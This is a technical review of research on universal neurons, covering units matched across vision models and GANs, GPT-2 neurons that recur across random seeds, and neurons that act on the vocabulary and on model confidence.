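The generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. A GAN cannot take a photograph as input the way a classifier does, so the researchers sampled 1,600 latent codes and recorded the generator's activations as it produced the pictures. They then gave those pictures to the discriminative models and recorded their activations too. This method limited the comparison to pictures that the generator can make, which for one version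 of StyleGAN2 are all of cats. Two GANs cannot be matched directly, because there is no straightforward way to make them produce the same picture.

Each unit in these models produces a map of activations, one value for each position in the picture. The maps vary in size, so the researchers enlarged the smaller map in each pair by interpolation to match the larger one. They then calculated the Pearson correlation over all pictures and positions. With 14 × 14 maps, each correlation would use 313,600 pairs of values. Units must fire in the same places to correlate strongly, so a nose detector and an ear detector would correlate poorly even though both fire on pictures of dogs. The search covered all layers.

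Two units counted as a match if each was among the other's five most correlated units. This looser form of the mutual-nearest-neighbour rule is weak protection against chance matches. Suppose two networks have 1,000 units each, and the correlations between their units are independent random numbers, so no unit has a real counterpart. Two units are mutual nearest neighbours if their correlation is the largest of the 1,999 values in its row and column of the correlation table. On average, about 500 pairs (1,000,000 / 1,999) would meet this condition, and allowing five neighbours would add more.

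Real correlations are not independent, so this calculation may be very inaccurate. The 2023 paper reports no baseline, but Dravid and colleagues applied the strict rule to untrained networks in their 2026 study and found few matches. Chance therefore probably does not explain most of the earlier matches either.

The researchers next kept only the generator units that had a match in every discriminative model. This removed many accidental pairs, but also any feature that even one model lacked. They did not compare the discriminative units with one another in this procedure. Two units that each correlate with the same generator unit at 0.7 could have a correlation as low as −0.02 with each other. However, the activation maps in the published examples look alike across all the models, so this extreme case is probably rare.

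The last step dealt with duplicates, since a generator may have several units for edges or for faces. The researchers compared the generator's units with one another, grouped those that were among each other's five closest matches, and called each group a concept.

### Which units matched

The search typically produced around 50 concepts for a given dataset and set of models. The researchers compiled separate dictionaries for individual ImageNet classes. For the tench, a fish often photographed with the person who caught it, the concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. The search used no human labels, and the researchers named the concepts afterwards by looking at examples.

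They did not report what share of each model's units had matches, but it must be small. A vision transformer of the size they used has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. If each of the 50 concepts took up five neurons, the matched neurons would be about 0.7% of the total. This share is not comparable with the 2015 figures for pairs of AlexNets, because a unit here needs a counterpart in every model.

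The matches tended to occur at similar depths, even though the search allowed any layer. The researchers illustrated four concepts. The units for the colour red were in layer 0 of one vision transformer and layer 1 of the other. The pairs for the other three concepts were in layers 6 and 7, 8 and 11, and 10 and 9. These four chosen examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the narrow range of depths at which the high-low frequency detectors appeared.

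A match between units does not guarantee that the human label for them is right. Matched units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 seemed to represent a dog's tongue, but both also fired on a dog whose tongue was not visible, at the place where it would have been. Dravid and colleagues presented this as a possible spurious correlation, with the units responding to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear.

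The researchers had no success with diffusion models that generate a picture by removing noise over many steps. They speculated that at each step the noisy picture determines the result more than any particular unit does. In their 2026 study, they used one-step diffusion models and found matches between units in these and units in several families of discriminative models.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared a much larger collection of 162 models. For each model, they measured how similar its responses were to the two pictures in every pair from a set of 22,248, and broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions, each a list of how strongly every picture belongs to it. They matched these dimensions one-to-one between models, rather than matching individual neurons, because they saw no standard way to match neurons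 across models. They then scored how consistently each dimension recurred, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Human raters could make no sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Differences in architecture, training objective, training data and model size did not explain which dimensions recurred. This supports Dravid and colleagues' view that some visual concepts emerge whatever the design, although nearly all these models learned from photographs that people chose to take. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between a dimension's universality and its contribution to its model's similarity structure. Studying only the dimensions that recur would therefore leave out others that contribute just as much to that structure.

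### Using matched units to steer a generator

Dravid and colleagues also used the matches to control what a generator produces. They started with image inversion, the search for a latent code that makes a generator reproduce a given picture. They ran the picture through a discriminative model and recorded the maps of its matched units. They then adjusted the generator's latent code z to maximise

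L(z) = average over matched pairs of Σₓ (Gₓ − μ_G)(Dₓ − μ_D) / (σ_G σ_D)

where Gₓ and Dₓ are the activations of the generator unit and the discriminative unit at position x, and the means and standard deviations come from the earlier matching. A separate penalty kept the latent code from becoming extreme. The discriminative maps stayed fixed throughout, and only the generator's activations changed.

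When the target was a photograph of a dog, this procedure made a StyleGAN2 trained on cats generate a cat in the dog's pose. Sketches and cartoons also worked as targets. The researchers had computed the original correlations on generated cats, so these results extend the evidence to other kinds of images. If the paired units had agreed only on generated cats, the dog's activation maps would have been a poor guide to the position of the cat's nose and ears. However, the researchers selected the pictures, and the procedure used many matched units together, so the results do not show that every pair generalises.

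The researchers also measured inversion quality on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with StyleGAN-XL. The baseline minimised only a perceptual loss, which measures how different two pictures look. PSNR measures pixel accuracy and SSIM measures local structure, and higher scores are better for both. LPIPS measures perceived difference, so lower scores are better.

| Guidance | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
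| Perceptual loss alone | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With DINO-ResNet50 matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| With CLIP-ResNet50 matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With matches across all five models | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

The gain in PSNR from using all five models corresponds to roughly 28% less squared error. Dravid and colleagues suspected that the matched units helped by constraining the picture's layout and by guiding the generator's early layers directly. Other spatial guidance might have helped as well. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with loosely correlated or randomly chosen pairs, which the paper does not do.

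To edit a picture, the researchers changed the generator's own activation maps and searched for a latent code that produced the new ones. When they shifted or enlarged the maps of all the matched units, the objects in the picture moved or grew. They also picked one or two units by hand and set their maps to the lowest value. In the examples in *Rosetta Neurons*, this emptied a glass of beer, removed food from a plate and reduced the flow of a fountain. The search could have lowered a unit's activation in any way the generator allowed, but it did so by removing the object, which ties the unit to the object more firmly than a correlation over random pictures does.

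Unlike switching off a single unit, changing the latent code can change every unit in the generator, so the edit does not show that the chosen unit caused the beer to appear in the glass. The researchers changed the latent code because they found that overwriting units directly caused visible flaws in large GANs. They also did not try the same edits with generator units that had no counterpart in other models, and those edits might have worked equally well.

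For the edits, Dravid and colleagues used the discriminative models only to help select the units. They did not test how changing a matched unit in ResNet50 or CLIP affects that model's output. The experiments therefore show that units in very different models can carry closely related information about a picture, but not whether a classifier relies on its matched units to classify the picture.

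## Five GPT-2 models compared neuron by neuron

*Rosetta Neurons* did not settle what share of a model's units recur in other models. Gurnee and colleagues measured this share in language models that differed only in their random seeds, and included a baseline in the measure.

### The models and the text

The comparison needed several copies of one model trained from different random seeds, and training them is expensive. Stanford CRFM (2021), a university research centre, had already trained five copies of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and five of GPT-2 medium (355 million), two sizes of the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each copy had its own seed and trained for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages.

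Many training runs crashed because numbers inside the attention layers, which move information between tokens, grew too large for their 16-bit format. Two changes to the attention calculation stopped the crashes, but the team suspected that many of the finished runs still had "structural flaws".

Gurnee and colleagues took one GPT-2 medium model as their reference and looked for counterparts to its neurons in the other four. Each model has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons, or 98,304 in total. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which each have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. Pythia differs from GPT-2 in its training data and in how it represents a token's position. It was also trained without dropout, which sets random values to zero during training.

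The researchers ran every model on 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a varied text collection that includes medical abstracts and web pages. They left out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each sequence.

They compared each neuron with every neuron in every layer of the other models. For two medium models, this means about 9.7 billion correlations. Storing all the activations first would take roughly 39 terabytes per model, at four bytes each. The researchers avoided this by rewriting the correlation in terms of running totals. If neuron i has activation x on a token and neuron j has activation y, then over n tokens

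ρ(i, j) = (Σxy − n·x̄·ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n·x̄²) · √(Σy² − n·ȳ²))

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The computer adds each new batch of text to the sums and can then discard the activations.

### Excess correlation, term by term

Take neuron i in the reference model, a, and let m be one of the other four models. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the best match: the highest ρ(i, j) for any neuron j in model m.
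2. Find the baseline: the highest ρ(i, k) for any unit k in a randomly rotated version of model m.
3. Subtract the baseline from the best match, and average the difference over the four models.

The result is the neuron's excess correlation. If its best matches average 0.8 and its baselines average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6.

To rotate a layer, the researchers put its activations in a table V, with one row for each neuron and one column for each token. They multiplied V by a square matrix R of random numbers drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Each row of the new table RV is a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer:

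Rₖ₁v₁ + Rₖ₂v₂ + … + Rₖₙvₙ

where v₁ to vₙ are the activations of the n neurons. In a matrix this large, the rows have almost the same length and are almost at right angles to one another, so multiplying by it is nearly the same as rotating the layer and then stretching it by a constant. Correlation ignores the stretching.

The rotated layer has as many units as the original and contains the same information, because one could recover every original activation from the mixtures. It lacks only the original neuron axes. If those axes had no special role in the network, the mixtures would match neuron i about as well as real neurons do, and its excess correlation would be close to zero. The axes have no special role in a network without nonlinearities. Brown, Vyas and Bansal explain in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) that the next layer of such a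 network can undo any rotation, so a given neuron could represent anything. A high excess correlation is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, meaning that the network treats its neuron axes differently from other directions.

### Why the best of 98,304 correlations needs a baseline

Anyone who searches through enough candidates will find a good match by luck. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with a simulation that draws 60 values for each of many unrelated variables and records the strongest correlation between one variable and any of the others. Every true correlation is zero, but the strongest one recorded is higher with 6,400 variables than with 800 (typically about 0.48 versus 0.42, by standard formulas).

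Chance correlations are a much smaller problem with 100 million tokens. If the tokens were independent and the activations roughly normal, a neuron's highest correlation with any of 98,304 unrelated neurons would be below 0.001. Real tokens depend on their neighbours, and neurons that rarely fire give noisier estimates. But even if only one token in a thousand counted as independent, the highest correlation would stay below 0.02.

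The baseline mainly controls for structure that whole layers share. Suppose two layers have 4,096 neurons each, and every neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with the same signal, such as how frequent the current token is. The rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated to that of any other neuron. Every neuron in the first layer then has a correlation of 0.36 with every neuron in the second. This correlation doesn't show whether the two layers contain matching units, because it is the same for every pair.

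Random mixtures reach even higher correlations in this example. In some of the 4,096 mixtures, most of the weight happens to have the same sign, so the common signal adds up while the unrelated activity partly cancels. The best mixture would correlate at about 0.56 with a neuron in the first layer. The neuron's excess correlation would be 0.36 − 0.56 = −0.20, and the test would correctly reject it.

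Suppose instead that a neuron has an exact copy in the other layer and is unrelated to the other neurons there. Its correlation with its best match is 1. Each mixture contains only a little of the copy, so the neuron's highest correlation with any mixture is about 0.06, and the excess correlation is 0.94.

Subtracting the baseline also raises the average correlation a neuron needs above 0.5. With a baseline of 0.2, its best matches must average more than 0.7. A neuron with a baseline of 0.55 could never count as universal, even with a perfect copy in every other model. The test may therefore miss neurons that recur reliably but respond to a signal that dominates their layer.

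### How many neurons passed

The table gives the share of neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5. The counts for the two smaller models follow from the percentages.

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |

(The percentages are as printed in the paper; 1,253 out of 98,304 is closer to 1.27%.)

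GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, even though it has fewer than half as many neurons. This surprised Gurnee and colleagues, who suggested that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow but left the question open. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small, but the proportion that are universal is less than a third as large. Dropout alone cannot explain the difference between the two GPT-2 models, since both used it.

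These shares depend heavily on the threshold, which the researchers chose without any principled basis. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried three thresholds on the same five copies of GPT-2 small, using 5 million tokens. After 300,000 training steps, the share of universal neurons was:

| Threshold for excess correlation | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.33% |
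| 0.5 | 5.71% |
| 0.6 | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes universal neurons almost five times as common. The figure at 0.5 is higher than the 4.16% in the original study. One likely reason is that Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately, so a neuron could count as universal in one pair without matching well in the others. They also used less text and models that had not finished training.

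Whichever threshold is used, most neurons in these models have no close counterpart. In the first layer of the 2015 image classifiers, by contrast, 83% of units had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, though that test did not subtract a baseline.

A neuron's best match was about equally good in all four of the other models. The gap between a neuron's highest and lowest best-match correlations averaged 0.049 across all neurons and 0.105 for universal neurons. A universal neuron with a best match of 0.85 in one model would therefore typically have one of about 0.75 in the model where it matched worst. So whether a neuron recurs depends much more on the neuron than on which two models are compared. A flaw in one of the Stanford runs also seems unlikely to have greatly reduced the count of universal neurons, since matches in that model would have been noticeably worse.

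The best matches also tended to be at the same depth, although the search covered all layers. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that neurons specialise by depth, and suggested that studies of larger models could save computation by comparing only nearby layers.

### What marks a universal neuron

The researchers compared the weights and activations of universal neurons with those of other neurons in the same layer to see what sets universal neurons apart. Layers differ a good deal, so in a comparison across the whole model, a property of the layers where universal neurons are common could look like a property of the neurons themselves.

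Universal neurons usually have large input and output weights. The GPT-2 models were trained with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, so large weights have to reduce the prediction error enough to offset the penalty. The researchers took this as a sign that universal neurons are important to the model, but the evidence is indirect because the size of a neuron's weights doesn't measure how much worse the model would perform without it.

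They also tend to have a large negative input bias, so their pre-activation, the sum that goes into the nonlinearity, is usually below zero. They fire only when the input matches their weights well enough to overcome the bias.

The pre-activations of universal neurons also have much higher skew and kurtosis than those of most other neurons. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its variation comes from rare, extreme values. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons come close to both. For comparison, a quantity that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of about 98.

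Gurnee and colleagues had expected this pattern from monosemantic neurons, which should stay inactive until their one feature appears. A neuron that adds up many small, unrelated contributions should instead have roughly normally distributed activations. But these statistics cannot show whether a neuron is monosemantic, because a neuron that fires on two unrelated features, each present on one token in two hundred, would have the same skew and kurtosis as one that fires on a single feature present on one token in a hundred.

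At the other extreme, some neurons fire on most tokens. Almost all of these have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so when they fire, they subtract part of their input from the residual stream. They are mostly in the first quarter of the network, and few have close counterparts in other models. The researchers listed this among the results they did not fully understand.

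### Why a recurring neuron should have one meaning

The published version of the paper gives two arguments for expecting universal neurons to be monosemantic. One draws on the small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where the features that mattered most for the network's performance had dedicated neurons. The same features should be important in models trained on the same data. If each model has dedicated neurons for those features, the neurons will match across models.

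The other argument is about probability. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each neuron represents a random selection of them. If each neuron represents one feature, it will have about ten exact counterparts among the 98,304 neurons of another model. If each represents two, there are about 50 million possible pairs, and the expected number of exact counterparts falls to 0.002. With three, it is practically zero. The figure of 10,000 features is invented, but the steep fall does not depend on it.

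However, two neurons can pass the test without being exact counterparts. Suppose one shared feature accounts for 70% of each neuron's variance, and features they do not share account for the other 30%. Their correlation is then 0.7, which is enough if the baseline is below 0.2. The argument therefore supports the claim that universal neurons have one dominant meaning, but they may also have secondary meanings that differ from model to model.

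### Testing what universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to classify them. Each test is a yes-or-no question about a token, such as whether it contains a digit or is written in capitals. They took some answers from the vocabulary itself and others from spaCy, a program that labels parts of speech and grammatical roles.

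A test explains a neuron well if knowing the answer removes most of the uncertainty about the neuron's activation. Let v be the neuron's activations, y the answers (1 for yes and 0 for no), β the fraction of tokens for which the answer is yes, and σ² the variance. The score is

1 − [(1 − β)·σ²(v | y = 0) + β·σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

The expression in square brackets is the average variance that remains after grouping the tokens by their answers. A score of 1 means that the answer completely determines the activation, and a score of 0 means that knowing the answer doesn't reduce the variance. Regression trees, a standard prediction method, use the same quantity to select the next question.

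For example, in a text of ten tokens, a neuron might have activations of 5 and 3 on the two tokens that contain digits, and 0 on the other eight. The variance over all the tokens is 2.76. It is 1 among the two tokens with digits and 0 among the other eight, so the remaining variance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and the score is 1 − 0.2/2.76, or about 0.93. If the answer to a different question is yes for five of the tokens, including the one with an activation of 5 but not the one with 3, the remaining variance is 2.72 and the score is only about 0.01.

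A high score is good evidence for an explanation because the neuron must fire when the answer is yes and stay inactive when it is no. Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations would test the first condition but not the second. However, the method can only confirm explanations that someone has thought to write as a yes-or-no question, and such a question cannot fully describe a neuron whose activation varies by degree.

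### Six families

The researchers sorted the universal neurons they could explain into families and called the result a partial taxonomy. The families overlap, since alphabet neurons are a kind of unigram neuron.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Example | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | a particular word or part of a word | the token "on" | first two layers |
| Alphabet | a letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | found for 18 of the 26 letters | not reported separately |
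| Previous-token | the token before the current one | a comma in the previous token | layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | how far into the text the token is | activation that varies with position, whatever the token | layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | a grammatical property | negation | no particular depth |
| Semantic | a topic or context | places in Japan | not reported |

Unigram neurons were the most common kind. It is not obvious why a model needs them, because each token already enters the residual stream as an embedding, a vector that identifies the token. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the embedding is too small to hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that unigram neurons extend it.

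Their behaviour gives some support to this idea. A common word can have four different tokens, with or without an initial capital and with or without a preceding space. The same letters can also be a whole word, or the start or middle of a longer one, as "an" is in "an", "anagram" and "gigantism". Several universal neurons may respond to the same letters but distinguish these cases differently.

Position neurons raise a similar puzzle, because GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position at the start. In principle, that vector could supply whatever the neurons compute. The researchers found these neurons by measuring the mutual information between activation and position.

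The researchers first found a single previous-token neuron, which seemed to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma. They then reran their unigram tests with every label shifted forward by one token and found many more. This shows how automated tests can add to inspection by hand, since nobody had to guess in advance which tokens the neurons would respond to.

Semantic neurons were the hardest to test, because no program can reliably identify what a passage is about. The researchers used labels for the parts of the Pile, such as medical abstracts, and topics they had labelled by hand. Besides the neuron for places in Japan, they found others for Canada and Latin America, and many that fire on any text that isn't in English. They thought their tests had missed many interpretable neurons of this kind.

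In the later layers, almost all universal neurons are easier to describe by the tokens they make more or less likely than by the inputs that activate them. Classifying neurons by activation alone is therefore least informative near the model's output.

The families support the prediction that universal neurons usually have a clear meaning, but the paper gives no comparable breakdown for neurons that failed the test, some of which presumably also respond to individual words or topics. The results show that recurrence is a useful way to find interpretable neurons, but not how much more often universal neurons are interpretable than others.

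### Near-duplicate neurons

Many universal neurons had near-duplicates within their own model. In one case, 105 neurons all responded to the marker that opens a sequence. Gurnee and colleagues found this surprising, because one neuron with larger output weights could apparently do the work of several and leave the rest free for other features. They offered five possible explanations:

- Weight decay rewards the model for spreading a computation over several neurons.
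- Dropout makes it risky to rely on a single neuron.
- Some of the neurons are left over from an earlier stage of training and no longer do anything useful.
- The neurons agree on a common feature, but each also responds to its own set of rarer features.
- The neurons form an ensemble, in which each computes the same feature with some independent error and the average is more accurate than any one of them.

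Weight decay is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Splitting an output weight of 4 into two weights of 2 reduces the penalty from 16 to 8, but the second neuron also needs its own input weights, which add to the penalty. With ReLU neurons, and ignoring biases, the reduction and the added penalty cancel exactly when the input and output weights are scaled to minimize the total penalty. With GELU, which GPT-2 uses, they cancel only approximately, so some incentive to split may remain. Dropout is also an unlikely cause, as the researchers pointed out, because these models apply it to the output of the whole MLP layer rather than to individual neurons.

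To test for exact copies, the researchers compared the input and output weights of neurons within each model and found each neuron's closest match. Universal neurons had much closer matches than other neurons did, but very few were exact copies. This counts against simple splitting, which would produce copies with the same input weights, and the researchers thought it favoured the last two explanations. Some unigram neurons respond to the same letters but treat capitals or word boundaries differently, which fits the idea that similar neurons share a common feature but differ in rarer ones. An ensemble would also need neurons that differ slightly, since exact copies make the same errors.

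Comparing weights cannot rule out that the near-duplicate neurons are left over from earlier in training, because neurons that are no longer useful need not have identical weights. Stanford CRFM saved 610 checkpoints of each model during training, so researchers could check whether the near-duplicates were once more useful than they are at the end.

The count of 1,253 universal neurons includes near-duplicates, so the number of distinct functions they perform must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The test lets several neurons share the same counterpart, so if the reference model has five near-copies of a neuron and another model has only one, all five can match it well. Duplicates also complicate experiments that switch off one neuron at a time. If the other copies still perform the same function, the model's output may hardly change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the feature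 doesn't matter.

### The verdict on neurons as a unit of analysis

In their January 2024 preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network ...". In the version published that June, they omitted this judgement and stated only that about 1–5% of neurons pass "a certain threshold of universality". In both versions, they recommend looking for universal neurons as a way to find interpretable parts of a model without human labels.

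The more cautious wording is easier to defend. A low share of matching neurons is evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis only if the models share features that individual neurons don't reveal. That may well be true, and the researchers suggested testing it by repeating the experiment with features from learned dictionaries instead of neurons. But part of the mismatch could arise because models trained from different seeds learn somewhat different things, as their differing predictions suggest. A neuron with no counterpart may also have a clear meaning in its own model. An explanation of that neuron would still be correct, but researchers could not reuse it for a model trained from another seed.

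Using universality as a search method requires several copies of the same model. Gurnee and colleagues studied small models because training larger ones from several seeds was too expensive. Dravid and colleagues later avoided this by matching neurons between existing models from different families, so they could study language models with up to 30 billion parameters.

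## Neurons that play the same role in the output of different models

The activation test, which only 1 to 5% of neurons passed, compares neurons by the inputs that activate them. Gurnee and colleagues also compared them by how their output weights affect a model's predictions and found several roles that comparing activations would not have revealed.

### How a neuron changes the logits

A transformer ends with an unembedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final residual stream gives the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

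If uₜ is the row for token t and w is a neuron's list of output weights, the neuron changes the logit of t by about

activation × (uₜ · w)

If the residual stream had only two entries, a neuron could have output weights w = (2, 0). If the rows of the unembedding matrix were (1, 0) for "1970", (0, 1) for "cat" and (−0.5, 1) for "the", their products with w would be 2, 0 and −1. With an activation of 3, the neuron would raise the logit of "1970" by 6, lower the logit of "the" by 3 and not change the logit of "cat". For a GPT-2 neuron, multiplying the whole matrix by w gives all 50,257 products without running any text through the model.

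Researchers can also use these products to compare neurons in different models. If two models have the same vocabulary, a researcher can check directly whether a neuron in one favours the same tokens as a neuron in the other. The output weights themselves cannot be compared directly, because the same direction can have different meanings in the two residual streams.

The product is an approximation. It leaves out anything that later layers do with the neuron's output, and it treats the normalisation step before the unembedding as fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from fixing the normalisation for the attention heads of GPT-2 small and found that it averaged 49% of the size of the true effect. They did not measure this error for single neurons, but the result is a reason to trust the list of favoured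 tokens more than the exact numbers.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used their automated tests to examine how universal neurons affect the logits of vocabulary tokens, and found three common patterns. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, for example all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering those of the rest.

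Three statistics of the effects are enough to tell the patterns apart. Here are their values for idealised neurons:

| Role | Effect on the vocabulary | Skew | Kurtosis | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 1% of tokens, 0 on the rest | 9.8 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Suppression | −1 on 1% of tokens, 0 on the rest | −9.8 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Partition | +1 on half the tokens, −1 on the other half | 0 | 1 | 1 |

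A neuron with high kurtosis strongly affects a few tokens, and the sign of its skew shows whether it raises or lowers their logits. Partition neurons have unusually high variance because they affect nearly every token.

None of these statistics depends on what the tokens mean. A neuron that raised a random 1% of the vocabulary would have the same kurtosis as one that raised only tokens for years. In practice, though, kurtosis seems to track meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) examined neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts in two 7-billion-parameter models. In Llama-2, the median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. In OLMo, the figure was 95%.

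Low kurtosis is weaker evidence that a neuron has no clear role. Avrahamy and colleagues split the weights of individual neurons into several components, each with a strong effect on its own small set of tokens. Removing one component selectively disabled the matching part of the neuron's behaviour. A neuron can therefore promote several sets of tokens that are hard to see in its output weights as a whole.

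### The same order of layers in every seed

To find where these neurons are, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the statistics for every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium models, using the cosine between the output weights and each token's row so that neurons with large weights would not dominate. Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network. At the very end, the pattern shifted suddenly to a much larger number of suppression neurons. The results were very similar across the five seeds.

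GPT-2 uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and to produce logits, which might have caused the pattern. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the results were largely the same. This analysis covers a much larger range of model sizes than the activation test, but it shows a looser kind of similarity, because two models can have the same proportion of suppression neurons in their last layers even if these neurons suppress different tokens.

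Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to fire just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from giving it too much probability. Many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same kind of token, which the researchers took as further evidence that similar neurons form an ensemble. The firing pattern fits this explanation, but they did not test whether removing some of the neurons makes the model's probability estimates worse.

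*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same classification to models that run a block of layers several times. In most of these models, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the final block, which runs only once, but in a model called Ouro, some are in the repeated block.

Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have two lists of input weights, g and v. With the Swish function, a smooth relative of ReLU, the activation is

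Swish(g · x) × (v · x)

The second factor can be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that such a neuron adds its output weights to the residual stream in some contexts and subtracts them in others. It can therefore promote years in one sentence and suppress them in another.

They also note that, in gated models, reversing the signs of both v and the output weights doesn't change what the neuron does. This reverses the skew of its vocabulary effects, so the same neuron would count as a prediction neuron in one version and a suppression neuron in the other, and skew alone cannot distinguish the two roles.

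The cosine between v and the output weights does not have this problem, because reversing both signs leaves it unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze calculated it for the neurons of 12 gated models. In every model, the median was positive in the early layers and negative at the end, so late neurons tend to remove the direction they detect in the residual stream. A neuron that detects signs that a year is coming next and lowers the logits of years would be an example. However, their measure does not involve the vocabulary, so it is only indirect evidence for a late suppression stage.

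### A neuron that changes confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium, which they expected to be important. Most simply fired on the first token of a sequence. But the 15th largest, L23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23), had the lowest variance of vocabulary effects of any neuron in the model.

A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities, because the increase cancels in the softmax. L23.945 comes close to this, and as layer 23 is the last layer, no later neurons can make use of its output. It can still act through the final layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the residual stream x just before the unembedding:

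LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean of x) / √(variance of x + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that, after subtraction of the mean, the residual stream has a length of 10 and lies entirely in directions that affect the logits. A neuron now adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to these directions. The total length becomes √(100 + 300) = 20, so LayerNorm divides by twice as much as before, and every logit is half as large. With three tokens, the result might be:

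| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The tokens keep their order, but the model gives A a lower probability. Entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. It is the sum of −p ln p over all the tokens, where p is a token's probability, and its maximum for three tokens is 1.10, when all are equally likely. Raising a language model's temperature setting, which divides all the logits by a constant, has the same effect.

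Gurnee and colleagues called L23.945 an entropy neuron and tested this explanation by fixing its activation at various values. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those with very large weights or very low variance of vocabulary effects. Higher activations of L23.945 greatly increased the LayerNorm scale and the entropy, while the rank of the correct next token mostly stayed the same. Because of the exclusions, the comparison shows that L23.945 differs from typical neurons, but not how a neuron with equally large weights and ordinary vocabulary effects would behave.

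In layer 22, the researchers found a neuron with large output weights in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886). Raising its activation reduced the LayerNorm scale and the average entropy. GPT-2 small had a more striking pair of this kind.

In some cases, however, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and the researchers concluded that the mechanism may be more complicated. One possible reason is that the residual stream already contains a large component in the opposite direction. The neuron's output would then partly cancel that component, so the total length would fall and the logits would grow. The researchers cautioned that forcing an activation to a chosen value does not show that the model normally uses the neuron to express uncertainty.

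### Entropy neurons in other model families

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied what these neurons do at their natural activations. They selected six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that had large output weights and whose effects varied little across the vocabulary. To measure each neuron's total effect, they replaced its activation with its average and recorded how much the model's prediction error on each token changed. They measured the direct effect the same way, but kept the LayerNorm scale at its original value. If the total effect is 0.05 and the direct effect is 0.01, LayerNorm accounts for 80% of the neuron's total effect.

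For 100 random neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

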